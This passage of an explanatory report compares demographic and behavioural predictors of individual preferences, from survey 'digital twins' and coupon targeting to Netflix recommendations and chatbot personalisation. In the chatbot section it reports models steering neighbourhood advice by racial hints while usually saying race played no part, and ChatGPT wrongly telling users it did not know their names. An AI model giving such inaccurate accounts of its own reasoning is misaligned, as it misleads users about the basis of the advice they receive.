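Predicting her answers from the item means alone gives errors of 20, 9 and 5 points. Adding her general tendency changes the errors to 16, 13 and 1, which is hardly an improvement overall. Most of what distinguishes her from other people is in the fourth column.

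Real answers follow a similar pattern. Ahn and colleagues' retest ceiling, based on 49 questions in Twin-2K-500, is 61.2% of the variance around the item means. The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 points of that and the person signal for only 6.4. The other 38.8% of the variance was noise. People therefore answer consistently enough for a good predictor to do far better than the twins did.

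The name "person-by-item signal" can mislead, because the signal also includes broad traits that raise a person's answers to some questions and lower them on others. A conservative, for example, may support some policies more than other people do and other policies less. These differences largely cancel out in the person's average, so this method counts them as question-specific, even though one fact about the person might predict them all. A record can reveal more of the signal when its contents relate more closely to the new question.

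### What the record recovers

Ahn and colleagues then measured how much various predictors could explain of the variation around each item's mean in the megastudy. They used the version of GPT-4.1 with the least random output, which gave the best results.

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with nothing about the person | 0.10% |
| GPT-4.1 with demographics | 2.19% |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 4.44% |
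| Ridge regression with the full record | 9.00% |

The full record explains twice as much as demographics, so past behaviour again predicts better than group identity. The twins' success is small but real, because when the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions to other people in the same study 10,000 times, the share explained never rose above 0.04%. But the most that any prediction could explain is probably about 61%, if answers in the megastudy are as stable as those in Twin-2K-500. The researchers had to assume this because megastudy participants answered each question only once.

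Ridge regression, the statistical model that learned from other participants' answers, gives every item in the record a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. It predicted better than GPT-4.1, so the record contained useful information that GPT-4.1 did not extract. Yet the regression also left most of the stable variation unexplained. A more flexible method might explain more, but much of the information needed may be missing from the record.

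The twins were slightly less accurate (75.8%) than a baseline that predicted the same answers for everyone (76.9%). This helps explain why an earlier evaluation of twins on the Twin-2K-500 questions had seemed encouraging. According to Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, those twins were 89% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but the average answer was 93% as accurate.

A person's earlier answer to the same question predicted their later answer much better than the rest of their record did. In Twin-2K-500, the earlier answer recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, while GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10% from a record that excluded it. The language model's weakness explains only part of this gap, because a ridge regression using the long record explained 15% of the variation around the item mean, while the one earlier answer explained about 37%.

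The twins' success also varied greatly with the question. Twin-2K-500 participants said how far they supported each of ten policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported it. The table compares those answers with answers to the other 29 questions, many of which come from experiments on judgement. All figures are percentages of the variance around the item means.

| Questions | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by an earlier answer |
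|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Other questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a quarter of the signal for people's own policy views and under 1% for what they think the public wants, although the answers to both contain plenty of stable variation. This is probably because the record included party and ideology, which are closely related to people's own support for policies but less informative about what they think the public wants, even when the policies are the same. The two sets of questions also used different answer scales, which may account for some of the gap. Ahn and colleagues caution that these figures can't show whether the record lacked relevant information or the model failed to use it.

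Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others, which seems to contradict this result. But the megastudy's political questions were less directly related to party. For example, one study asked about attitudes to people who donate to both parties, and knowing which party someone supports may not help much in predicting those attitudes. A broad label such as "politics" is therefore a poor guide to whether a person's record will help predict their answers.

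### Relevance and length

Several experiments that varied the length or content of the record suggest that most of a long record adds little. When Peng and colleagues replaced the full record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, the twins performed about equally well. Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis gave mixed results. At GPT-4.1's default randomness setting, the summary explained slightly more of the variance than the full record (3.7% against 3.1%), but at the least random setting it explained less (2.5% against 4.4%).

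Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested relevance more directly by predicting people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Using only the parts of the record most relevant to the traits being predicted worked nearly as well as using the whole record, and occasionally better. Using demographics alone worked less well. In another dataset, collected during the pandemic, twins given only COVID-related memories made the worst predictions, even though those memories are also personal history.

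Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. It covers everyday subjects such as work, family, spending and time use, and contains more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. The twins predicted answers to 183 questions withheld from the same survey. The best average correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the megastudy's figure.

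The German record was longer than the one in Twin-2K-500, but length probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann added questions to the record in stages, starting with those on which people's answers varied most, and the gains diminished after the first three-quarters. A more likely explanation is that the record and the withheld questions came from the same survey and dealt with related parts of people's lives. You can predict a good deal about how someone spends their time from their employment status and family situation. The researchers did not vary relevance separately, so their results support this explanation but don't prove it.

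If relevance matters this much for chatbots too, a user's reactions to earlier career advice should be more useful than a much longer history of recipes and travel plans when a system decides how to discuss leaving a job. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested preferences between chatbot replies.

### Why interviews and surveys seemed to work better

Park and colleagues found a much larger gain with their AI stand-ins. Adding two-hour interviews and survey answers raised accuracy on the General Social Survey from 60.4% with demographics alone to 72.8%, whereas the full record in the megastudy raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Differences in the two studies' measures, baselines, models and questions each account for some of the gap.

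The difference in accuracy measures makes the megastudy's gains look smaller. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, which left about 20 points between the same-for-everyone baseline and the retest ceiling. The megastudy gives partial credit for near misses. On a similar measure in Twin-2K-500, the gap is only 6 points, so information about individuals can raise the score far less.

Correlations avoid this problem, but only if researchers calculate them in the same way. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. When they compared each person's five choices with the simulation's, the average correlation was 0.56 when the simulation used demographics and 0.48 when it used interviews. Differences between the games inflate those figures. When they instead compared real and simulated choices across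 people within each game, interviews did better than demographics, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.04.

The correlations on the General Social Survey were high even when calculated across people, as in the megastudy. With interviews alone, they averaged 0.57 for questions with ordered answers and 0.65 for yes-or-no questions. These are estimates of the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, which tend to be higher than ordinary correlations. But six numerical questions, which needed no such estimate, averaged 0.67, so the choice of measure can't explain most of the difference from the megastudy's 0.20.

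The demographic baselines also differed. Park and colleagues used only age, gender, race, party and ideology, while the megastudy's 14 facts also covered religion, education, income and household size. A fuller profile leaves less for a person's history to add, but the difference in baselines can't explain why the full record itself had such low correlations in the megastudy.

Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than GPT-4.1, and a stronger model may make better use of a record. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither outperformed GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma tested more recent open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Yet Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, reached 69.0% on the General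 Social Survey when Park and colleagues gave it the interviews and surveys, achieving about 70% of Opus 5.5's improvement over demographics. The megastudy has no results for Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much that model would have helped there.

The strongest explanation is that the interviews and surveys were more relevant to the questions. The interviews covered people's life stories and views on society, and the General Social Survey covers work, religion, family and politics. Even after Park and colleagues dropped 27 overlapping questions, participants had directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews and had given a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

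This overlap also helps explain why even much shorter interviews worked. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points and left about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. A random fifth of a two-hour conversation still contains many facts about a person's work, family and beliefs.

The richer information also brought the simulations closer to the individuals they represented. With demographics alone, a simulation matched the person's own answers 61% of the time and the answers of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation 64% of the time. In the megastudy, by contrast, even with the full record, the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to the people's.

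The economic games provide the clearest evidence that accuracy depends on what is being predicted, because the people, interviews and model were the same as for the General Social Survey, which asks about attitudes and circumstances. Neither the two-hour interviews about people's lives nor the surveys improved predictions of choices in the games, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and no version of the simulation did better than predicting the average choice. People's own choices were also less consistent in the games, with a retest correlation of 0.44. But even after Park and colleagues corrected for this inconsistency, the correlation between the interview-based predictions and people's choices was only 0.19, compared with 0.66 for ordered questions and 0.70 for yes-or-no questions on the General Social Survey.

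## Shops and streaming services: purchase and viewing records against demographics

Retailers lose money when they misjudge what customers want, so marketing researchers have spent decades measuring the value of each kind of customer data, usually by its effect on profit. Streaming services have run similar comparisons on films.

### Who should get a coupon

A coupon pays for itself only if it persuades someone to buy who otherwise wouldn't have. A brand that sends one to a loyal customer is discounting a sale it would probably have made anyway. The brand therefore needs to predict how each household responds to price, which is different from predicting how often it buys.

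*The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby, 1996) estimates how much information about households would be worth to a brand choosing which coupons to send them. For every $1.00 that sending everyone the same coupon adds to net revenue, it estimates that choosing coupons based on one observed purchase would add $1.50, and using a fairly short purchase history would add $2.50. However, the paper uses the same model of demand to choose the coupons and to estimate what they would earn, so any exaggeration of the differences between households would also exaggerate the profit.

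Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, avoided this problem by testing each model's choices against later purchases. They used 22 months of supermarket records from 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, and asked which households the mayonnaise brand Hellmann's should offer a price of $3.00 instead of $4.79. The test had four steps:

1. Train a model on the first 15 months to predict whether a household will buy at each price.
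2. Choose the more profitable of the two prices for each household.
3. In the last seven months, find the visits on which the shelf price happened to match the chosen price.
4. Scale up the profit from those visits to stand for all the household's visits.

For example, if a model assigned the lower price to a household that made ten visits, two of them during a discount, only the profit from those two would count. The researchers ran the test with eight kinds of model, from simple regressions to neural networks, and gave each one three sets of facts about the households. The five basic demographic facts were income, family size, retirement, unemployment and single motherhood, the same ones Rossi and colleagues used. The ten extra facts included age, education and the number of cats and dogs.

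| Basis for choosing who gets a coupon | Average profit, in cents per household per visit | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets one | 5.5 | – |
| Everybody gets one | 6.5 | – |
| Five demographic facts | 5.4 | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Fifteen demographic facts | 6.1 | 5.5 to 6.6 |
| Fifteen demographic facts and purchase history | 7.1 | 6.3 to 7.4 |

Sending everybody a coupon is the same-for-everyone baseline here. Targeting by the five basic facts earned less profit than this baseline with every model, and on average no more than sending no coupons. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 cents, so small differences between models are unreliable, but adding purchase history raised profit with all eight models.

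The most profitable model, at 7.5 cents, was a ninth kind that estimates each household's tastes directly from its own purchases. Compared with sending no coupons, it gained 2.1 times as much as sending everybody one, not far from the 2.5 times that Rossi and colleagues had calculated. The best gain from demographics alone was 1.1 times that of sending everybody a coupon.

Smith and colleagues also removed the demographic facts from seven of the models and kept the purchase history. Average profit rose from 7.1 to 7.2 cents, so demographics added nothing useful once the models had the purchase history. Orlikowski and colleagues found much the same when they added attributes to a rater's ID.

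Purchase history was useful mainly because it showed who buys at a discount. In every model, households that had often bought mayonnaise on offer were much more likely to get a coupon, while most demographic facts made little difference. The results may somewhat overstate the value of purchase history, because the researchers counted only the profit from each visit and ignored stockpiling. People who look for discounts may be the most likely to buy a cheap jar now and skip the next purchase.

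Across all the models, predictive accuracy and profit were almost uncorrelated. The model that gave the highest average probability to what households actually did was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using only the five basic facts. Its coupons earned 5.2 cents, less than offering no coupons. Households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of visits, so a model can score well by predicting that nobody will buy. Even a correct prediction that someone will buy doesn't show whether a coupon would change what she does.

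### Records of something else

A household's past mayonnaise purchases are about the most relevant history a mayonnaise seller could use. Shiller (2020) used a much less relevant history, web browsing, to estimate what people would pay for Netflix when it still rented DVDs by post. Personal prices based on browsing histories would have raised profits by 13%, compared with 0.25% for prices based on demographics.

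An earlier version of the study, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2016), used 2006 data on 61,312 computer users, including how often each person visited each of 4,788 websites and demographics such as age, income, ethnicity and region. Visits to Amazon and Wikipedia, for instance, were associated with a willingness to pay more. No single site needs to be a strong predictor, because a model trained on tens of thousands of people can combine thousands of weak ones.

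These profits are simulated. Netflix charged everyone the same prices, so Shiller had to infer how people would respond to other prices by assuming that its existing prices were the most profitable. He also had to guess who subscribed from how many pages they viewed on the Netflix site. Both figures depend on these assumptions, so the large gap between them is more trustworthy than either percentage.

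If a seller bases prices on past purchases of the same product, a customer who realises that paying full price today means a higher price tomorrow can hold off buying. Prices based on browsing histories mostly avoid this problem, because few people would change their browsing across thousands of sites to get a cheaper subscription.

### Recommending films

Netflix introduced its first recommendation system in 2000 and based it on collaborative filtering, the method that Li and colleagues later applied to opinion polls. A simple version works like this:

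1. Find other viewers who gave similar ratings to the films that the user has rated.
2. Look up how those viewers rated a film she hasn't seen.
3. Average their ratings, giving more weight to the viewers most like her.
4. Recommend the films with the highest predicted ratings.

*Demographic filtering* changes the first step by looking for viewers of the same age, gender or country. Both methods use other people's opinions and differ only in how they choose those people. In this invented example, a 30-year-old woman has not yet seen a space documentary.

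| Viewer | Crime series | Romance | Space documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, a woman of 30 | 5 | 2 | ? |
| A man of 67 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Another woman of 30 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Collaborative filtering would rely on the older man's rating and predict a 5, while demographic filtering would rely on the other woman's rating and predict a 2.

Netflix tested whether age and gender improved its predictions of people's film ratings when it already had their past ratings. In *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization (Part One, from 1998 to 2006)*, a former vice-president of product who writes as Gib recalls that adding age and gender did not reduce the prediction error, and that knowing a few films someone liked helped much more. Gib gives no figures for this test.

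Two things limit what this result shows. First, many households shared an account, and only 2% of members used the separate profiles Netflix had introduced, so the age and gender on file may not have belonged to everyone whose tastes the ratings reflected. Second, the test involved predicting how people rated films, most of which they had presumably chosen to watch. Age might predict who chooses a film for teenagers better than it predicts how much those viewers enjoy it.

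Ten years later, Netflix's Todd Yellin said, "Geography, age, and gender? We put that in the garbage heap." *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste* (Morris, 2016) reports that the company used one algorithm worldwide and clustered viewers by taste, so someone in New Orleans could share a profile with someone in New Delhi.

Morris gives the example that 90% of the anime watched on Netflix was watched outside Japan. But most subscribers also live outside Japan. If Japan had 2% of the subscribers and 10% of the anime viewing, the average Japanese subscriber would watch five times as much anime as the average subscriber worldwide. Nationality would then be a useful clue about a new user, even though most anime viewers were not Japanese.

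Netflix still states that its recommendations don't use demographic information such as age or gender. They do use preferred language, which is related to country, and a viewing record can contain clues to age and gender. Netflix does collect age and gender for another purpose. When the Australian consumer group CHOICE downloaded the personal data Netflix held on its accounts, age and gender appeared only for the subscription with advertising.

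Scientific American reports that some other services add age, gender and location to their recommendation systems because customers don't rate things reliably. This use of demographics is sensible when a customer has little history, as every new customer does.

### The cold start

In a cold start, a system can begin with the average for a new user's group and rely more on her own ratings as they arrive, but it is difficult to decide how quickly to make that shift.

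Suppose a service wants to know how much a new user likes documentaries, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among people in her group, true liking has variance *v*. Each rating she gives also contains noise with variance 2*v*, because some documentaries are better than others and she may be tired some evenings.

If the service guesses the group average, its average squared error is *v*. If it uses the average of *n* of her own ratings instead, the noise partly cancels out and the error is 2*v* ÷ *n*. The best prediction combines the two and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller error:

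weight on her own average = *n* ÷ (*n* + 2)

The group average gets the rest. If her group's average is 6 and her own ratings average 9, the prediction changes as follows.

| Ratings so far | Weight on her own average | Predicted liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 8.7 |

The group average therefore matters most at the start, and its influence never quite disappears. A system can instead combine her ratings with the average for all users. Under these assumptions, even one rating combined this way is more informative than her group, unless group membership explains more than half of the stable differences between people. It explained about 6% in the earlier example of blunt and hedged answers. Two ratings are more informative than her group however much the groups differ.

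This makes the changeover look faster than it often is, because it assumes that every rating measures the taste the system wants to predict. More generally, the weight after *n* ratings is *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*), where *k* is the variance due to everything other than that taste, divided by the variance due to the taste. In Ahn and colleagues' survey, which covered many subjects, a person's general tendency to give high or low answers made up only 6.4% of the variance around the item means. For an estimate of that tendency, *k* is about 15, so one answer would get a weight of 6% and eight answers 35%.

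Marketers often use *hierarchical* models, which estimate this balance from the data. The best model in the mayonnaise study was hierarchical. It relied mostly on what similar households did when a household had few purchases, and more on the household's own record as that grew. Rossi and Allenby, in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* (2003), point out that the usual version assumes tastes follow a bell curve, so it pulls its estimates for people with unusual tastes strongly towards the middle. The people who differ most from their group therefore wait longest for good predictions. In the table, the user who loves documentaries gets a prediction of 7 after giving her first one a 9, while someone whose tastes match the group average gets good predictions from the start.

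A business can also wait before deciding anything about a customer. Kaefer, Heilman and Ramenofsky (2005), in *A neural network application to consumer classification*, sorted people who had not yet bought a type of product into good and bad prospects for direct marketing. They found that waiting for a few first purchases worked better than the traditional approach of using demographics alone. While it waits, however, the business treats everyone alike or misses a customer who would have responded at once.

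Netflix asks each new user to pick a few titles they like, which gives it some information about their tastes before they watch anything. Users who skip this step get a varied selection of popular titles that isn't tailored to their age or gender. Once they start watching, their viewing replaces those first choices, and recent viewing counts for more than older viewing.

### What carries over to chatbots

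A chatbot could copy much of this by starting from what most people prefer and adjusting towards each user's own choices, at a rate that depends on how relevant those choices are. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a shop records people choosing repeatedly among the same items.

The average household in the mayonnaise study bought mayonnaise about six times in 22 months. PRISM-X participants each supplied about six conversations, yet their history added far less to the pooled model than purchase history added to a coupon campaign. The households' records also included some 160 visits on which they saw the price and bought nothing. More importantly, every purchase was of the same few products that the models had to make predictions about, whereas a chatbot user's six conversations might cover a recipe, a family quarrel and an election.

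Collaborative filtering also needs different people to judge the same thing. Millions of viewers may have rated one film, but a chatbot writes a new reply to almost every request, so two users rarely judge the same reply. A chatbot developer therefore has to compare users on general qualities of the replies they liked, such as length or directness, or have a model learn them. The personal codes in PRISM-X were an attempt at this.

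Explicit ratings may be scarce as well. Netflix once encouraged members to rate at least 50 films in their first two months. According to Gib, it needed fewer ratings once most members were streaming, because whether someone kept watching was a strong enough signal. The equivalent signals from a chatbot are harder to interpret. A user who ends a conversation after one reply may have got what she needed or given up, and a long conversation could mean interest or repeated failure.

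However, unlike a customer walking down an aisle, a chatbot user explains what she is looking for. PRISM-X suggests that her message may already contain some of what her history would reveal.

The mayonnaise study also suggests that a chatbot developer shouldn't choose a personalisation method only by how well it predicts ratings. A method can accurately predict that a user will like most replies without helping to decide which reply to write. Testing the resulting replies on users, as PRISM-X did, avoids this problem.

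Profit is also an imperfect measure of what people want. In the 2016 version of his study, Shiller estimated that personal prices would leave customers slightly worse off overall, with some paying nearly twice as much as others for the same service. The browsing data predicted what people would pay, and the seller would gain from those predictions. A chatbot company that measures success by subscriptions or time spent could likewise use a person's history to make accurate predictions without giving that person better replies.

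## What chatbots do when they know or guess who the user is

Group identity is usually a weak guide to what one person wants, but a chatbot may still act on it. *Demographic steering* means changing an AI system's output by telling it the user's group or letting it guess. This can happen unintentionally, because a language model bases each reply on everything in the conversation, including details the user mentioned for other reasons.

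### How identity reaches a chatbot

Some users state their identity. ChatGPT lets them write a profile, called Custom Instructions, which it adds to their conversations. Its Memory feature can also save facts from earlier chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, reports that the most common single memory was the user's name, and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. A name often suggests a gender and an ethnic background. A dialect can do the same, as can a remark about volunteering for a charity that serves Black neighbourhoods.

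Many people don't know that a chatbot keeps facts about them. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, studied 400 ChatGPT users in spring 2025 and found that 60% had stored memories. More than half of those people had not known that the feature existed.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, tested whether a user's profile and a conversation with that user have the same effect on a model's answers. They had GPT-4o play 1,000 invented people asking for career advice. Six open models then answered 18 questions about values, mostly work-related, after reading either a person's profile or that person's conversation. With both kinds of information, most models expressed different values for users of different ages and levels of education, and the shift was largest between the youngest and oldest users. Human raters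 found that the invented users openly mentioned an average of 3.6 of their five attributes, so the models didn't have to infer much from the conversations.

However, the profile and the conversation often led to different answers. Zhong and colleagues compared the answers a model gave after reading a person's profile with those it gave after reading the same person's conversation, and then with those it gave after reading a stranger's conversation. The first difference was 90% to 100% as large as the second, depending on the model. The measure is rough because it counts how often a model chose each option across all 18 questions and ignores which question each answer belonged to. Still, it suggests that the same facts about a person can have quite different effects depending on how a model receives them.

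A model may also miss the identity that a researcher meant to signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 requests with various signs that the user was Black and asked it to guess the user's race.

| Sign that the user was Black | How often GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|
| An explicit statement | 99% |
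| A first name | 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names |
| African American English | 10% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% |

GPT-5.2 could also answer "unknown", and it may have done so out of caution even when it had some evidence. The low figures therefore don't prove that names and dialect have no effect on its replies.

### Stereotyped recommendations

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on about 120,000 invented requests for help choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, in a phrase such as "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or a reference to something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no sign of it. The researchers used government statistics to find what share of people in each recommended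 place belonged to the user's racial group. Afterwards, they asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations.

The table shows the average share for neighbourhoods recommended by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| User | No sign of race | Model said race played no part | Model said race played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
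| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

The models usually acknowledged the influence of race when a Black, Hispanic or Asian user had stated it, but rarely when the user had only hinted at it, so the middle column comes mostly from hints. The shift is smaller there, but it affects people who never asked for race to matter and who would get a misleading answer if they asked the chatbot about it. A chatbot's explanation of its own reply is more generated text, and it can be wrong even about plain facts. Wang and colleagues had people ask ChatGPT whether it knew their name. It replied that it didn't in 39% of the cases where the user had put the name in their settings.

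The hints in this experiment may be stronger than those in ordinary requests. Kantharuban and colleagues chose them by asking each model what it associated with each group, so they tested each model on its own stereotypes. Dialect alone had little effect on the recommendations, and the effect was only sometimes statistically significant.

Users who stated their race could also get a narrower choice of neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. A Black user might reasonably want to live near other Black people, but a list that leaves out most of the places where Black residents live could still serve that user badly.

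When users didn't mention their race, the default recommendations resembled the ones given to users who said they were white. White users therefore got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their background.

### What changing only the name shows

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI found much smaller effects when they varied only the user's name. They took the opening messages of real chats and had six OpenAI models answer each one for users with different names. Another language model then judged whether the difference between two replies fitted a harmful stereotype.

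One message asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A model might choose either meaning at random, so a single pair of replies proves nothing. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype from the pairs that fitted it:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

Suppose a model gives education projects to 60% of women and 50% of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. In 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering. In 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of pairs, the reverse happens. The net rate is the difference, 10%, and it would be zero if men and women had the same chance of getting each project type.

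In a random sample of English messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the other models stayed below 1%. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy or other aspects of quality by gender or race. They also compared some models before and after the later training stage that uses feedback to improve replies, and found that this stage made the biases 3 to 12 times smaller.

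These results are reassuring about names, a realistic cue because ChatGPT often has access to them. They are less informative about race than about gender, because human raters agreed less with the automated judge on racial stereotypes. An average over all messages also includes many requests, such as division problems, where a stereotype is unlikely to appear. OpenAI still includes a similar test in its safety report for GPT-5.6.

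### Why a test with one cue can mislead

A name may be too weak a cue to show how a model treats people whose identity it knows more clearly. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions with six cues to the user's age, gender or ethnicity. The questions included requests for medical, legal and salary advice, health claims to check, and moral disputes from Reddit. For each cue, they made 24 comparisons between groups, each covering one type of question and one attribute.

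When the name appeared in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation, only one of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. When the user stated the attribute in the message, 20 did. Real people's earlier conversations, taken from PRISM, produced differences in nine comparisons, but another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those. A company's conclusion about whether its model treats users alike would therefore depend on which cue it tested.

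Some of the differences could matter to users. When told a user's age explicitly, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older groups. But each gender or ethnic group had about 10,500 responses on a topic with 100 questions, so even a gap of about two percentage points would be statistically significant. The researchers also didn't control what the earlier conversations were about, so some of the differences may come from the subject of those conversations rather than from who the user is.

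Tonneau and colleagues found similar inconsistency in 14.8 million prompts, using GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, choosing questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They measured how each identity cue, such as a name, changed the replies compared with the same request without one. The changes for Black and white users were almost identical when the kind of cue was the same, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race.

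Even the direction of the bias depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue showed better outcomes for Black users and another showed worse ones, and both differences were larger than chance would explain. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that a test with a single cue would contradict the result from most cues 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

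This happens partly because a cue changes more than who the user appears to be. Dialect also changes the grammar of the request, and an earlier conversation adds length and new subjects. One of the small models, OLMo 2, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its advice than in the advice of the other two models. So preventing a model from guessing race would not necessarily remove such a gap.

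### What people wanted and what their own chatbots did

People can also welcome personalisation by identity. Wang and colleagues note that people may want a chatbot to consider their culture when it suggests food but not when it recommends jobs. They asked 1,200 Americans, half of them Black and half white, which of 60 requests a chatbot should personalise. The most popular were what to cook for dinner (66%) and how to discuss strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%), while 21% wanted personalised help with computer code.

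People therefore do want some career advice adapted to them, but they object to chatbots using the wrong facts. An answer about someone's strengths can draw on their occupation and experience without considering their gender. Participants also disagreed about personalising answers on work in general. When asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% said not to personalise professional topics, and 9% said to personalise only those.

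In a separate field study, 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts with personalisation switched on. The researchers measured personalisation as the share of recommendations outside the five most common answers. On most topics, this share was higher than the share of people who had wanted personalisation. That is weak evidence that the chatbots personalise too much, because their answers are partly random, and two users can get different film recommendations without the chatbot using anything it knows about them.

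The evidence of too little personalisation is stronger. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer about cuisines, and Ethiopian food to four. It suggested a dating app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom were queer men.

Most comparisons between men and women, or between Black and white users, showed no significant difference, but the study had only about 200 people in each group per chatbot and could have missed small differences. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods, with preliminary signs that men's cards had slightly higher fees and their neighbourhoods slightly higher incomes. American law restricts advertisers from targeting housing and credit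 by gender, but it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's advice.

The same researchers then repeated some questions with invented users and found much larger differences. When the request stated the user's race, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of white users. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, only one got that recommendation. Experiments that state the user's race, including the one by Kantharuban and colleagues, can therefore show how a model responds to such statements, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

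Black participants and women worried more than white participants and men about both stereotyped and generic answers, and more often wanted a chatbot to take their race or gender into account. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because these users get defaults designed for somebody else unless they turn on personalisation, which exposes them to stereotypes. A single on-off switch can't resolve this, since it doesn't let someone accept recipes tailored to their identity but refuse financial advice that changes with it.

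### Choosing which facts matter

A chatbot that knows many facts about a user still has to decide which are relevant to a request. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested how people and models make this decision. They used facts about real people, such as their jobs, interests and preferred formats, that a model had extracted from their chats. Three human judges and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether each fact should affect the answer to a new request.

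Each human judge marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Fewer than 40% of the facts a model selected were also selected by most of the human judges. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a computer-themed holiday for someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

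Even when the models received only facts that most human judges considered relevant, the judges rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than a generic one. The users themselves might have decided differently, since the judges were assessing replies meant for strangers and agreed only moderately with one another.

These results suggest caution about using behavioural history as well as identity. Many of the extracted facts were wrong, often because a model had turned one event into a lasting trait. For instance, one recorded a single translation request as "is learning French". Training on human judgements reduced the overuse of facts and raised the share of a small model's selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

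### Three tests for using identity

Whether a chatbot should use an attribute depends on three questions: whether the attribute predicts what the user would prefer, whether the user wanted the chatbot to use it, and whether using it changes the user's access to information or opportunity. The answers can differ, as they do for the woman deciding whether to leave a secure job and start a business.

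Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about leaving her job to start a business. If it knows only that she is a woman, it might stress the value of a steady income, suggest a small venture she could run from home and not mention investors. If she has also told it that she wants to employ ten people within five years, has savings for a year and could return to her profession if the business failed, it could ignore her gender and use those details instead. It could then explain, as it would to a man in the same position, how to test demand before resigning, how long the savings would last and when to approach investors.

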